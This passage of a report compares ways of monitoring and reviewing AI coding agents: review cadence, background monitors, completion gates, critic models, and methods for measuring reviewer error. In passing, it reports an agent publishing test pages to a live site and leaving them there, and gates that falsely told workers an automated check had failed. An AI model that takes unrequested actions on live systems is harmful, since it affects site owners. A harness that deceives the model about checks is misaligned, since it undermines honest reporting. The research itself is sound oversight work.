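| Every 3 steps | 33.3% | 2.38 | 20.8 | 33.0% | 0.48 | 9.1 |
| Every 5 steps | 34.0% | 1.75 | 10.1 | 30.7% | 0.39 | 4.6 |
| Every 7 steps | 26.3% | 1.33 | 6.0 | 31.0% | 0.42 | 3.5 |
| LivePlan | 26.7% | 1.47 | 2.2 | 35.3% | 0.51 | 2.2 |
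| Cadence | 42.3% | 1.03 | 5.9 | 39.7% | 0.48 | 4.0 |

Cadence solved the most tasks in both settings, although its 13-task lead over LivePlan with fixed tools could be due to chance. With free commands, it used fewer tokens than the worker alone because the runs were shorter. That doesn't necessarily save money, since a token from GPT-5.2 costs more than one from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

LivePlan beat the regular adviser in its own developers' tests but lost to it here when the worker used free-form commands. It probably lost because it has to recognise what each action is for, which is harder with a free-form command than with a tool called "edit file". With Moatless's fixed tools, LivePlan beat reviews at every fixed interval. A team choosing between rules and regular checks should therefore consider whether its worker uses free-form commands or fixed tools before looking at either set of results.

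Most of Cadence's lead over the fixed intervals didn't come from its schedule. The monitors in the table that checked at fixed intervals could only give advice, while Cadence could also discard an action. Wang and colleagues tested the two features separately, using free commands:

| Schedule | Can it discard actions? | Solved | Monitor calls | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 5 steps | No | 34.0% | 10.1 | 1.75 |
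| Adaptive | No | 35.0% | 6.8 | 1.11 |
| Every 5 steps | Yes | 42.0% | 8.0 | 1.20 |
| Adaptive | Yes | 42.3% | 5.9 | 1.03 |

The ability to discard actions added seven or eight percentage points to the share of tasks solved, while the adaptive schedule added at most one. The schedule did cut the number of calls by roughly a third or a quarter. A monitor that could discard actions and checked every three steps solved slightly more tasks than Cadence (45.7%), though that difference could be due to chance, and it made twice as many calls.

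A fixed schedule with a review every seven steps solved only 33.3% of the tasks with almost as many calls as Cadence, which suggests that the timing of calls matters as well as their number. But Cadence fell to 36.0% when its first interval was seven steps, and to 34.0% when the interval grew by six each time. Its standard setting was the best of the five the researchers tried on these 300 tasks, so it may not do quite as well on other work.

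### Supervision or help from a stronger model

Cadence's monitor was more capable than its worker, so part of the gain came from a better model helping to solve the task. One task was to make Django clear an object's identifier after deleting the object. The worker added this to Django's standard deletion code, but Django deletes objects that nothing else depends on through a separate, faster path. When the worker tried to submit, the monitor, which had worked out the repair as well as found the mistake, discarded the submission and told the worker to change the fast path.

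The monitor also depended on when its checks ran. Cadence's published algorithm doesn't trigger a check on submission, so the check fell on that step by chance. With Moatless, 23 of the failed runs ended before the first check. Checking whenever the worker claims to have finished would close both gaps.

With GPT-5-mini as the worker, the gain from Cadence fell from 25.3 points to 4.67. Cadence raised the number of tasks solved from 145 to 159 and token use from 0.35 to 0.46 million per task. Wang and colleagues suggest that the gain was smaller partly because GPT-5-mini finished in fewer steps, leaving fewer chances to intervene. A smaller gap in ability between the two models may be another reason. The same worker solved at least 165 tasks when the simple monitor advised it every three steps, so Cadence wasn't clearly better than a fixed interval here. It did use fewer tokens than the simple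 monitor, which used about 0.58 million per task.

LivePlan's results mix the two effects in the same way, because its developers chose advisers stronger than the workers. They argued that an adviser without an advantage has nothing to offer. The LivePlan and Cadence teams also tested rules that sent only standard messages, without a second model. These rules raised the share of tasks solved by 1.7 to 5.8 percentage points in the LivePlan study and by 1.7 and 7.0 points in the Cadence study. A team whose worker is already the best model it can afford should probably expect gains closer to these.

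### Review that doesn't make the worker wait

LivePlan and Cadence both pause the worker while a model reads the run. *Wink* (Nanda, Maddila and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that lets the worker continue, used at Meta, where developers run coding agents inside their editor and expect quick answers. At fixed intervals (every five steps in one test), Wink starts reading the run in the background. After each action, the software checks for a finished verdict. If the verdict reports a problem, the software adds advice to the worker's conversation without showing it to the developer.

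Wink checks for ignored instructions, changes nobody asked for, loops and repeated failures in using a tool. About 29% of the runs at Meta had at least one of these problems. Nanda and colleagues turned Wink on for half the traffic over 15 days. With Wink, token use per session was 5.3% lower, engineers stepped in 4.2% less often, and the share of tool calls that failed fell from 5.29% to 5.07%. Sessions were also 4.3% shorter, but that could be chance.

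These gains are small, but they come from developers doing their ordinary work. The study doesn't measure whether the finished code was correct, so a fall in interventions could also mean that engineers overlooked some problems.

The paper's most striking figure, a 91% recovery rate, is less reliable because it has no comparison group, and workers also get out of trouble on their own. It comes from runs where Wink gave advice once and a model acting as judge decided whether the worker had recovered. In a separate test with a comparison group, Wink found a problem in 18.6% of its checks when it only watched and in 15.1% when it also gave advice, so the advice reduced the problems by less than a fifth.

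Some advice also arrived too late, because the worker had already recovered. When Wink pointed out that a worker had strayed from its instructions, the worker sometimes stopped to ask the developer what to do. Nanda and colleagues thought these interventions were justified, but they still took up the developer's attention.

### Waiting for an event

Event-driven review works best when a program can tell whether the work is going well. In *Agent-MD*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) used it to manage simulations of how clay loses water as the air around it dries. They ran 15 simulations, covering five kinds of clay at three humidities, in 120 segments. After each segment, a program without a language model checked whether quantities such as the clay's water content had settled, then continued the simulation, accepted the result or triggered a review.

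A review can start when measurements look odd, records conflict about which file a simulation started from, a run fails for an unknown reason, the rules don't determine what to do next, or a batch ends and someone had requested a review of it. A language model can then read the collected evidence and recommend an action, but a program checks the recommendation before anything happens. To limit costs, the system ignores repeats of the same error and caps the number of calls to the model. If the model is unavailable or gives an invalid answer, a person has to decide.

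Only one of the 15 simulations needed a review, and that alarm was false. No language model ran during the campaign. The program had stopped a healthy simulation because it seemed to have reached its limit, at 60.1 million time steps. But this count included steps from the previous humidity, and only 18.0 million belonged to the current one. The false alarm did little harm because no work was lost. After the researchers corrected the count, the simulation continued from its saved state and finished 6 million steps later.

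The researchers later gave GPT-5.5 the evidence from this case without the answer, and it found the mistake. It also solved a second case, in which a leftover file from an early test looked like a valid starting point. Two cases are too few to reliably estimate how often it would be right.

This kind of review can use very little compute because it needs no model calls. The rules may still have missed errors, since the study didn't have a second reviewer check the results they accepted. The clay simulations also suit rules unusually well, because the program could measure whether the water content had settled. The online shop has no similar way to measure whether its discounts are wrong.

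### Reminders, completion gates and a separate critic

In coding, the most obvious event to trigger a review is the worker's claim that it has finished. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, compared review at that point with reminders during the work. They tested seven models on about 30 command-line tasks and about 30 bug reports, with three attempts at each.

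The workers rarely tested their changes as they went. On the command-line tasks, only 6% to 14% of their editing turns were followed by a recognisable check before the next edit. A reminder told the worker to run what it had changed and read the result. A completion gate stopped the worker when it tried to finish. The strictest gates told it that an automated check had found the task incomplete, although no such check had run. In independent review, a separate critic model tried out the finished work and sent its findings back.

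| Review | Gain, command-line tasks | Cost compared with no review | Gain, bug reports | Cost compared with no review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders during the work | 3.5 to 5.4 points | 0.90 to 1.12 times | −0.3 to 3.6 points | 0.85 to 0.89 times |
| Gates that reject the first completion | 2.1 to 6.0 points | 1.60 to 1.76 times | 4.1 to 6.2 points | 1.48 to 1.56 times |
| Independent review | 5.9 to 9.5 points | 1.13 to 1.25 times | 3.9 to 6.6 points | 1.00 to 1.04 times |

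The ranges cover several versions of each design, averaged over the seven models. Results for a single model are much less certain, because one more success in about 85 attempts changes its score by 1.2 points.

One version of the reminder was triggered by events, arriving after every edit, and another came at a fixed interval of every third turn. Both used the same wording and were limited to four reminders. Reminders after edits produced gains of 3.5 points on the command-line tasks and 3.6 on the bug reports, while reminders every third turn produced gains of 3.8 and 3.1. The exact timing of a reminder doesn't seem to matter much when the wording is always the same.

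The strict gates in effect falsely reject every correct solution. They still raised the average score, so forcing a second look fixed more work than it broke. But on the command-line tasks, the worker typically took another 12 to 19 steps after one of these rejections, often on work that was already right. Rechecking can also do damage. After a milder gate prompted it to double-check a website, Kimi-K2.7-Code published pages to test the system and left them there, so it failed the task.

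Independent review had the best results for its price. The critic was Qwen3.7-Plus, which cost less per token than six of the seven workers, so help from a stronger model probably doesn't explain the gain. The critic started without the worker's conversation and could run the work but had instructions not to change it. In one task, the worker had to write a pattern that finds dates in lines containing a network address. The worker's tests all put the address first. The critic tried a line with the date first, the pattern failed, and the worker fixed it.

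Zhang and colleagues also varied what the critic saw. Some critics received only the task and the worker's changes, while others also received the full record of the worker's actions. On the command-line tasks, adding the record raised the gain from 5.9 to 8.4 points with one set of critic instructions and from 6.9 to 9.5 with the other. This may be because much of that work, such as setting up a server, leaves little trace in a list of changed files. On the bug reports, the record helped with one set of instructions and hurt with the other. Including the record also made the critic 29% to 43% more expensive. The researchers recommend showing only the task and the changes by default, which is close to what Cognition does with its reviewer.

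More review brought smaller gains. With one critic reviewing once, the workers solved 62.7% of the command-line tasks at $0.47 per attempt. Four critics reviewing the same version raised this to 65.8% at $0.62, and four rounds with one critic raised it to 66.1% at $0.77. The critics themselves cost about $0.14 in both cases. The extra rounds cost more because the worker revised its work again after each one, whereas the four critics gave all their objections at once.

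Review at the end can also come too late. In one run, the critic correctly found that a program didn't clean up after cancelled jobs, but the worker reached its 45-minute limit before finishing the repair. So some gates also intervened after 80% of the allowed time if the worker was still busy. With this change, one strict gate's gain rose from 2.1 to 6.0 points on the command-line tasks and from 4.1 to 6.2 on the bug reports.

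### What one 60-step run would cost

The studies use different tasks, models and prices, so this example compares the review schedules on one run under the same assumptions. Suppose the run has a 2,000-token task description and 60 steps, each of which adds 1,000 tokens to the record. Each review produces 500 tokens and takes 10 seconds, during which the worker waits. The reviewer costs $2 per million tokens read and $6 per million written, close to the $1.79 and $5.37 that Zhang and colleagues list for Qwen3.7-Max. The event-driven reviewer runs when the worker changes an existing test at step 20, commits its code at step 40 and claims to be finished at step 60. False alarms are independent.

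| | Three events | Every 5 steps | Every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 3 | 12 | 60 |
| Cost if the reviewer reads only new steps | $0.14 | $0.20 | $0.54 |
| Cost if it reads the whole record each time | $0.26 | $0.86 | $4.08 |
| Time the worker waits | 30 seconds | 2 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Most steps an error can spread | 19 | 4 | 0 |
| Chance of a false alarm, at 1% per check | 3% | 11% | 45% |
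| Chance of a false alarm, at 5% per check | 14% | 46% | 95% |

What the reviewer reads can matter more than how often it reviews. Reading the whole record at every step costs $4.08 because the early steps are billed up to 60 times. Many providers charge less for text that a model has recently processed, and charging a fifth of the normal price for that text cuts the total to about $1.06. Reading only the new steps costs even less, but the reviewer then can't notice that step 40 contradicts something the worker saw at step 3.

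If the reviewer reads only new steps, checking every five steps instead of at three events adds $0.06 and 90 seconds, and cuts the furthest an error can spread from 19 steps to four. Checking every step removes those last four steps but adds another $0.34 and eight minutes. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, it also makes a false alarm about four times as likely. That is hard to justify for edits that the worker can undo. The team can make each refund or e-mail an event that triggers a review, and check the other steps less often.

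Waiting for reviews may cost more than the model. If a developer whose time costs $60 an hour has nothing else to do during the run, the delay costs $0.50 with three events, $2 with a check every five steps and $10 with a check at every step. Running the reviews in the background, as Wink does, removes that cost, but if each of the worker's steps takes five seconds, the verdict arrives two steps late. That is soon enough to correct a wrong edit but too late to stop a payment.

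## Measuring how often a reviewer is wrong

The false-alarm rates of 1% and 5% in the cost example were assumptions, and a team needs its own figures before deciding how far to trust a verdict. A team that examines only flagged changes will find its reviewer's false alarms but not its misses, the faulty changes it approved. Those faults turn up later as customer complaints or not at all.

### Checking the work that nobody flagged

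Suppose the online shop's verifier has judged 1,000 changes and flagged 40. Developers examine all 40 and find real faults in 30, so three quarters of the flags are right. They still can't tell whether the verifier caught most of the faults or only a few.

To find out, they pick 96 of the 960 unflagged changes at random and examine them just as carefully. Three have faults. At that rate, the 960 unflagged changes contain about 30 faults (960 × 3/96), so the verifier caught about 30 of 60 faults, or half.

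This estimate rests on only three faults, which makes it very uncertain. The exact 95% confidence interval for 3 in 96 runs from 0.65% to 8.9%:

| | Unflagged changes with faults | Faults missed | Share of all faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end | 0.65% | 6 | 83% |
| Best estimate | 3.1% | 30 | 50% |
| High end | 8.9% | 85 | 26% |

The verifier may be catching anywhere from about 25% to 83% of faults. Correcting for having checked a tenth of the group would narrow this range slightly. If the developers checked 384 changes and found 12 faults, the same calculation would give a range of 37% to 66%.

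Even if all 96 changes had been sound, the 960 could still contain about 30 faults, because when a sample of n has no faults, the true rate could be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) gives a real example. Models had labelled the tasks in a security benchmark according to whether their materials were consistent, and people rechecked 90 of the tasks without seeing the labels. They found two wrong labels, both on tasks that the models had called inconsistent. They found no errors among the 40 sampled tasks that the models had called consistent, but the paper warns against treating this as a limit on the error rate. A true error rate of 7% could still produce that result.

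A purely random sample also wastes effort when faults are rare. Jarmak describes a set of 1,000 items with 950 routine passes, 30 borderline cases and 20 clear defects. A random sample of 100 would include about two defects, so missing one would change the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. She recommends drawing a fixed number from each group, such as 40, and then weighting the results by how common each group is in real work.

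Weighting the sample can change the estimated ratio of misses to false positives. In *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), an audit of 650 records that a model had labelled found 73 misses and 14 false positives, or about five to one. The paper puts the actual ratio at about 21 to one, presumably because each unflagged record in the sample stood for many more that nobody checked. It also uses a small pilot to decide which records to check next. For this model, the pilot pointed to checking more unflagged records. After a rule about location had removed many of the misses, it pointed to checking more of both flagged and unflagged records.

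### An error analysis, step by step

An error analysis starts with deciding which verdicts were right (the ground truth). The team writes down its criteria, and people apply them without seeing the reviewer's verdict. In the shop, they would work out the correct totals for a few orders by hand from the terms. They need the option to answer "undecided", since even Wang, Pradel and Liu couldn't settle most of their suspicious patches.

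The team then samples both flagged and unflagged cases. It counts missing verdicts separately, because including them more than halved TeamBench's false-approval rate.

Next, two people read each wrong verdict and independently write down its cause. They read some cases before choosing categories, so that the categories fit this reviewer's failures. When several things went wrong in a run, Jarmak recommends recording the earliest one that changed the run's chances of success. Suppose a worker plans to edit the wrong module, edits it, runs the test from the wrong folder and misreads the result. The bad plan led to the other three mistakes. To check whether a step was the cause, each person asks whether the run could still have failed in the same way if that step had been correct and everything before it unchanged. If so, the step is probably a symptom.

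Models are not yet reliable enough to determine the cause of a failure on their own. Jarmak cites a 2025 study of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, in which the best automatic method correctly identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the decisive step in 14.2%. A model can still sort the cases and suggest causes for people to check.

The team then measures how well the two coders agree. The plain percentage can mislead, because people who give the same answer most of the time will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected by chance, then

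κ = (p − e) / (1 − e).

In Jarmak's example, two people each pass 90 of 100 items and fail 10, and they agree on 90. By chance, both would pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the items and both would fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so e is 82%. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, which is much less impressive than 90% agreement. If both people passed everything, they would agree on every item, but kappa would be undefined and neither would have shown any ability to spot a bad item.

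A low kappa often means the definitions are unclear. The coders should then discuss their disagreements, revise the definitions and try again on new cases. A high kappa means only that they apply the definitions the same way, and both may still be wrong.

Finally, the team separates the reviewer's errors from the worker's by asking who introduced the fault and who was supposed to catch it. The shop's worker introduced the discount bug, and the verifier missed it. In Jarmak's view, a verifier is responsible for a miss only if someone assigned it that check. If the shop had asked its verifier only to confirm that the tests ran, the instructions would be at fault. For a watchdog, the team also needs to know whether an intervention changed the outcome, which requires a comparison such as the replay placebo.

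### Who was to blame when Cadence failed

Wang and colleagues, who developed Cadence, analysed 284 runs that had failed under their own monitor. Two of them independently attributed each failure to the monitor or the worker (kappa 0.98). They worked out the causes together on 100 runs, then coded the rest separately (kappa 0.92).

| Blamed on | Cause | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Misdiagnosed the cause of the bug | 76 | 26.8% |
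| Monitor | Found the cause but gave poor guidance | 65 | 22.9% |
| Monitor | Bad timing: the run ended before the first check | 23 | 8.1% |
| Worker | Accepted good guidance but didn't carry it through | 112 | 39.4% |
| Worker | Ignored good guidance | 8 | 2.8% |

By this count, the monitor was to blame for 57.7% of the failures and the worker for 42.3%. But the split depends heavily on the rule Wang and colleagues chose. They blamed the worker only if the monitor had given timely, correct guidance that the worker failed to carry out, and blamed the monitor for everything else. A worker could misunderstand the bug, edit the wrong file and submit the result, and the failure would still count against the monitor for not correcting the worker.

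The rule is useful to developers who want to improve a monitor, because it includes every run that better monitoring might have saved. But it is a poor measure of how often the monitor is wrong, because it doesn't distinguish failing to save a run from ruining one. A misdiagnosis might have had no effect on a worker that was already lost, or it might have led a worker away from the right code, and Wang and colleagues don't count these cases separately. In the 23 runs with bad timing, the monitor made no judgement, so the schedule was at fault. Without those runs, the monitor misjudged 141 of the 284 runs, or about half.

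The high kappa doesn't support the rule. With this split between monitor and worker, a kappa of 0.98 means the two coders disagreed on only about three runs. Both were applying the same rule, and two coders who blamed the worker by default might have agreed just as well.

Wang and colleagues also left out failures in which the worker ran out of steps. Across the two settings, 354 of the 600 runs failed, and they excluded 70 of these. A monitor that keeps sending a worker back can use up the worker's steps, as happened to MiniMax in Vasudev and colleagues' experiment. Depending on how many of the 70 excluded failures the monitor was responsible for, its share of all failures could be anywhere from 46% to 66%.

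The successful runs offer a partial check on this kind of judgement. Two experts read all 246 and judged that 112 would probably have failed without the monitor's help, with almost perfect agreement (kappa 0.94). But the worker had solved 22 of those 112 tasks when it ran alone. Chance may explain some of these, since each task ran only once without the monitor, but experts can agree this closely and still be wrong about what would have happened.

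### Testing a verifier with known answers

A team can test a verifier by giving it submissions the team knows to be good or bad and counting the wrong verdicts. This way, it doesn't have to wait for real work to go wrong.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, used this method to check the official verifiers of several benchmarks. They had built a system that writes verifiers and wanted to score it against the official ones, so they needed to know which official verdicts they could trust. Where a benchmark supplied a correct solution as a list of actions or a patch, they derived other submissions from it:

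| Submission | How to make it | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Use the known correct solution | pass |
| Equivalent | Add something harmless, such as an extra lookup | pass |
| Near miss | Leave out one step or change one value slightly | fail |
| Empty run | Do nothing | fail |

They also tested the submissions. If they deleted one of the verifier's checks, at least one submission had to expose the deletion, because otherwise the submissions weren't testing that check. They ran everything three times to see whether any verdict changed. When a verdict was unexpected, a person decided whether the verifier or the submission was at fault. If the reference solution failed in their own environment, they dropped the task instead of counting the failure as the verifier's error.

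On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service at an airline and a bank, the official verifier judged every submission correctly on 89 of 146 tasks. On another 33, it accepted at least one near miss and caught only 53% of near misses on average. The other 24 were airline tasks in which the correct solution changes nothing in the database. On 23 of these, the verifier checked only the database, so an agent that did nothing would get full marks.

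The verifier didn't reject any equivalent solution. But an extra lookup is a very mild variation, so this is weak evidence of how it would treat a worker that solved the task differently.

In the shop, the known-good submissions would include a correct checkout that displays "Free shipping" and another that displays "Shipping: €0.00". The known-bad ones would include the unchanged code and the version that gives free shipping on a €110 order with a 20% discount. The team could run this set every time it changed the verifier.

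### Auditing the official verifiers

Zhang and colleagues also had a language-model agent, the auditor, look for defects in the code of verifiers that are programs. The auditor listed the points where the verifier's decision changes from pass to fail. For each point, it wrote a correct submission just within what the task allows and a wrong one just outside it. It also reported any defects it suspected from reading the code.

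A suspected defect had to survive several checks. The lines the auditor cited had to exist and contain what it described. A second agent, the refuter, then saw only the finding and the code and tried to disprove the finding, for example by showing that another check would catch the problem first. Any doubt counted against the finding. If a surviving defect could be turned into a submission, the researchers ran that submission through the real verifier and confirmed the defect only if the score matched the prediction.

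They also tested the auditor on two verifiers, one they had written to be correct and one with a planted defect. The auditor reported nothing on the first and found the defect in the second. This is a useful control, but a test on two verifiers gives almost no information about how many defects the auditor misses.

In the audit of Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark with a separate grading program for each task, the auditor reported 723 findings for 82 tasks. Of these, 715 cited real code, and the refuter did not reject 158. The researchers ran submissions to test 70 of those 158. They confirmed 36 and disproved two, and one failed to run. The other 31 were inconclusive because the reference solution didn't get full marks in the researchers' environment.

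They confirmed defects in the official verifiers of six benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Tasks tested | Confirmed defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | 82 | 27 tasks accept a wrong submission or reject a correct one |
| τ²-bench | 146 | 33 tasks accept a near miss, and 24 accept an empty run when they compare the database |
| DeepSWE | 106 | 36 tasks give full marks to a correct patch with one block of changes removed |
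| MCP-Atlas | 500 | 72 tasks get a different verdict on identical input, and 47 reject a correct paraphrase |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 33 | 6 tasks accept a faulty output |
| TB-Science 0.1 | 39 | 3 tasks accept a faulty output |

Most of the defects made verifiers too lenient. Of the 158 findings on Agents' Last Exam that survived the refuter, 91 described a grader that was too lenient and 29 described one that was too strict. One grader compared five totals but never checked which customer each transaction belonged to, so it would give full marks even if every transaction were assigned to "unknown customer". Liu and colleagues had found that defects in their own graders more often made them too strict, but they mostly came across defects when a strong model failed unexpectedly, while Zhang and colleagues deliberately looked for wrong work that passes.

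The true number of defects may be higher, because nobody ran submissions for the hundreds of findings that the refuter rejected. It rejected most of them as intended behaviour or exaggerated severity, and some of those judgements may have been wrong. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) makes the general point that an error rate calculated only on the findings a system keeps doesn't show how many real ones it dropped. Checking a random sample of the rejected findings would give an estimate, as checking a sample of unflagged changes does for the shop.

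### Planted faults and natural ones

Planting faults takes little effort, and the team knows exactly where to look for them, but a planted change may not make the work wrong. On Terminal-Bench, Zhang and colleagues made 133 altered versions of correct results, for example by cutting the solution script short or changing a number in an output file. The official tests accepted 44 of them, an apparent miss rate of 33%, but people who examined the 44 found that 34 still met every requirement of the task. That left 10 real misses among 99 wrong results, or about 10%, provided that the 89 rejected versions really were wrong.

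The same can happen with code. On DeepSWE, removing a single line from the correct patch left its score at full marks on 50 tasks, but in at least 18 of these, the line was a comment or documentation. The researchers therefore report only the 36 tasks where they removed a whole block of changes. Removing a block is more likely to break something, although some of these removals may have been harmless too.

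Planted faults can also be too easy to catch. Many of the hardest faults come from misunderstanding the request, and a script that deletes a line doesn't reproduce those. Cuadron and Gupta used mistakes that agents had submitted as finished work, and their ten reviewers did barely better than guessing. Mistakes like these are better for estimating how often a reviewer will miss something in practice, though planted faults are more useful for checking that a reviewer can still catch a particular kind of fault after someone changes the reviewer.

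Measuring how often a reviewer is wrong requires enough different cases. Kwon tested versions of a code-review system on eight pieces of code with planted defects, running each three times. One version found the defect in 22 of 24 runs and another in 14. If the runs are treated as independent trials, the difference looks convincing (p = 0.017). But a version usually found a given defect every time or never, so repeating the runs added little information. Counting by case raises the p-value to 0.0625, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Kwon estimates that 12 to 25 different cases would be needed, and running the same eight more times would not be enough.

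### When the ground truth is wrong

The people or references used to judge whether a verdict was right are also sometimes wrong, and their errors matter most when faults are rare. If the shop's developers wrongly call 2% of sound changes faulty, they would report about two nonexistent faults in the sample of 96 unflagged changes. If two of the three faults they found were not real, the estimate of missed faults would fall from 30 to 10, and the share of faults that the verifier caught would rise from 50% to 75%. Each apparent miss is therefore worth checking again.

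Test cases that are supposed to be clean can also contain errors. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes an automated auditor that objected to items its researchers had prepared as correct. Some of the objections were right. One report claimed a run that no file had performed, and one description gave a column a different name from the one in the data file. If the researchers had counted these objections as false alarms without reading them, they would have recorded their own mistakes as the auditor's.

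*Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) examines the reference answers used to grade models that turn questions into database queries. Two experts checked 153 reference queries, including all 73 that an earlier process had flagged and samples of the others. They ran each query and judged it using only the question and the structure of the database. They agreed on 94.1% of the queries (kappa 0.863). An estimated 12.2% to 22.8% of the references were defective, and three quarters of the variance in that estimate came from the group that nobody had examined before. A reviewer scored against those references could be marked wrong on a substantial share of questions it had judged correctly.

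### When the model or the tasks change

A measured error rate describes one version of a reviewer on one kind of work. Jarmak recommends measuring it again whenever the model, the criteria, the format of the submissions or the subject changes. A provider can update a model without changing its public name. She advises teams to store the reviewer's version, instructions and flagging threshold with every verdict they check, since otherwise they can't tell what caused a change in the error rate.

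The share of faults a reviewer catches can change even if the reviewer stays the same. Suppose the shop's verifier catches 80% of obvious faults and 20% of subtle ones. If the worker makes 30 of each, the verifier catches 24 obvious faults and 6 subtle ones, or half of the total. A better worker makes only 5 obvious faults and 25 subtle ones. The verifier catches 4 and 5 of these, or 30% of the total. It appears to have become worse, although fewer faults reach customers (21 instead of 30).

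A team can tell these causes apart by regularly running the reviewer on a fixed set of cases with known answers. If the catch rate falls on current work but results on the fixed set hold steady, the work has probably changed. If both fall, the reviewer or the software that runs it has changed. Jarmak suggests also rerunning the old version, because if it too does worse than before, the problem is probably in the test environment.

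The team also needs to know how much the results vary when nothing has changed. The language model used as a judge in MCP-Atlas gave different verdicts on identical input for 72 of 500 tasks (14%), even with its temperature set to zero. If a few verdicts change after an update, the update may therefore not be the cause.

A fixed set eventually stops resembling the team's work, and developers may tune the reviewer to the cases in the set. Jarmak advises adding cases when production failures reveal something the set doesn't cover, but not silently replacing the old ones. For a while, the team runs both the old and new sets and reports the results on the cases they share. It then starts a new series of measurements, so that nobody mistakes a change in the test for a change in the reviewer. Throughout, people keep checking a sample of current work, including changes that the reviewer approved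 without comment.
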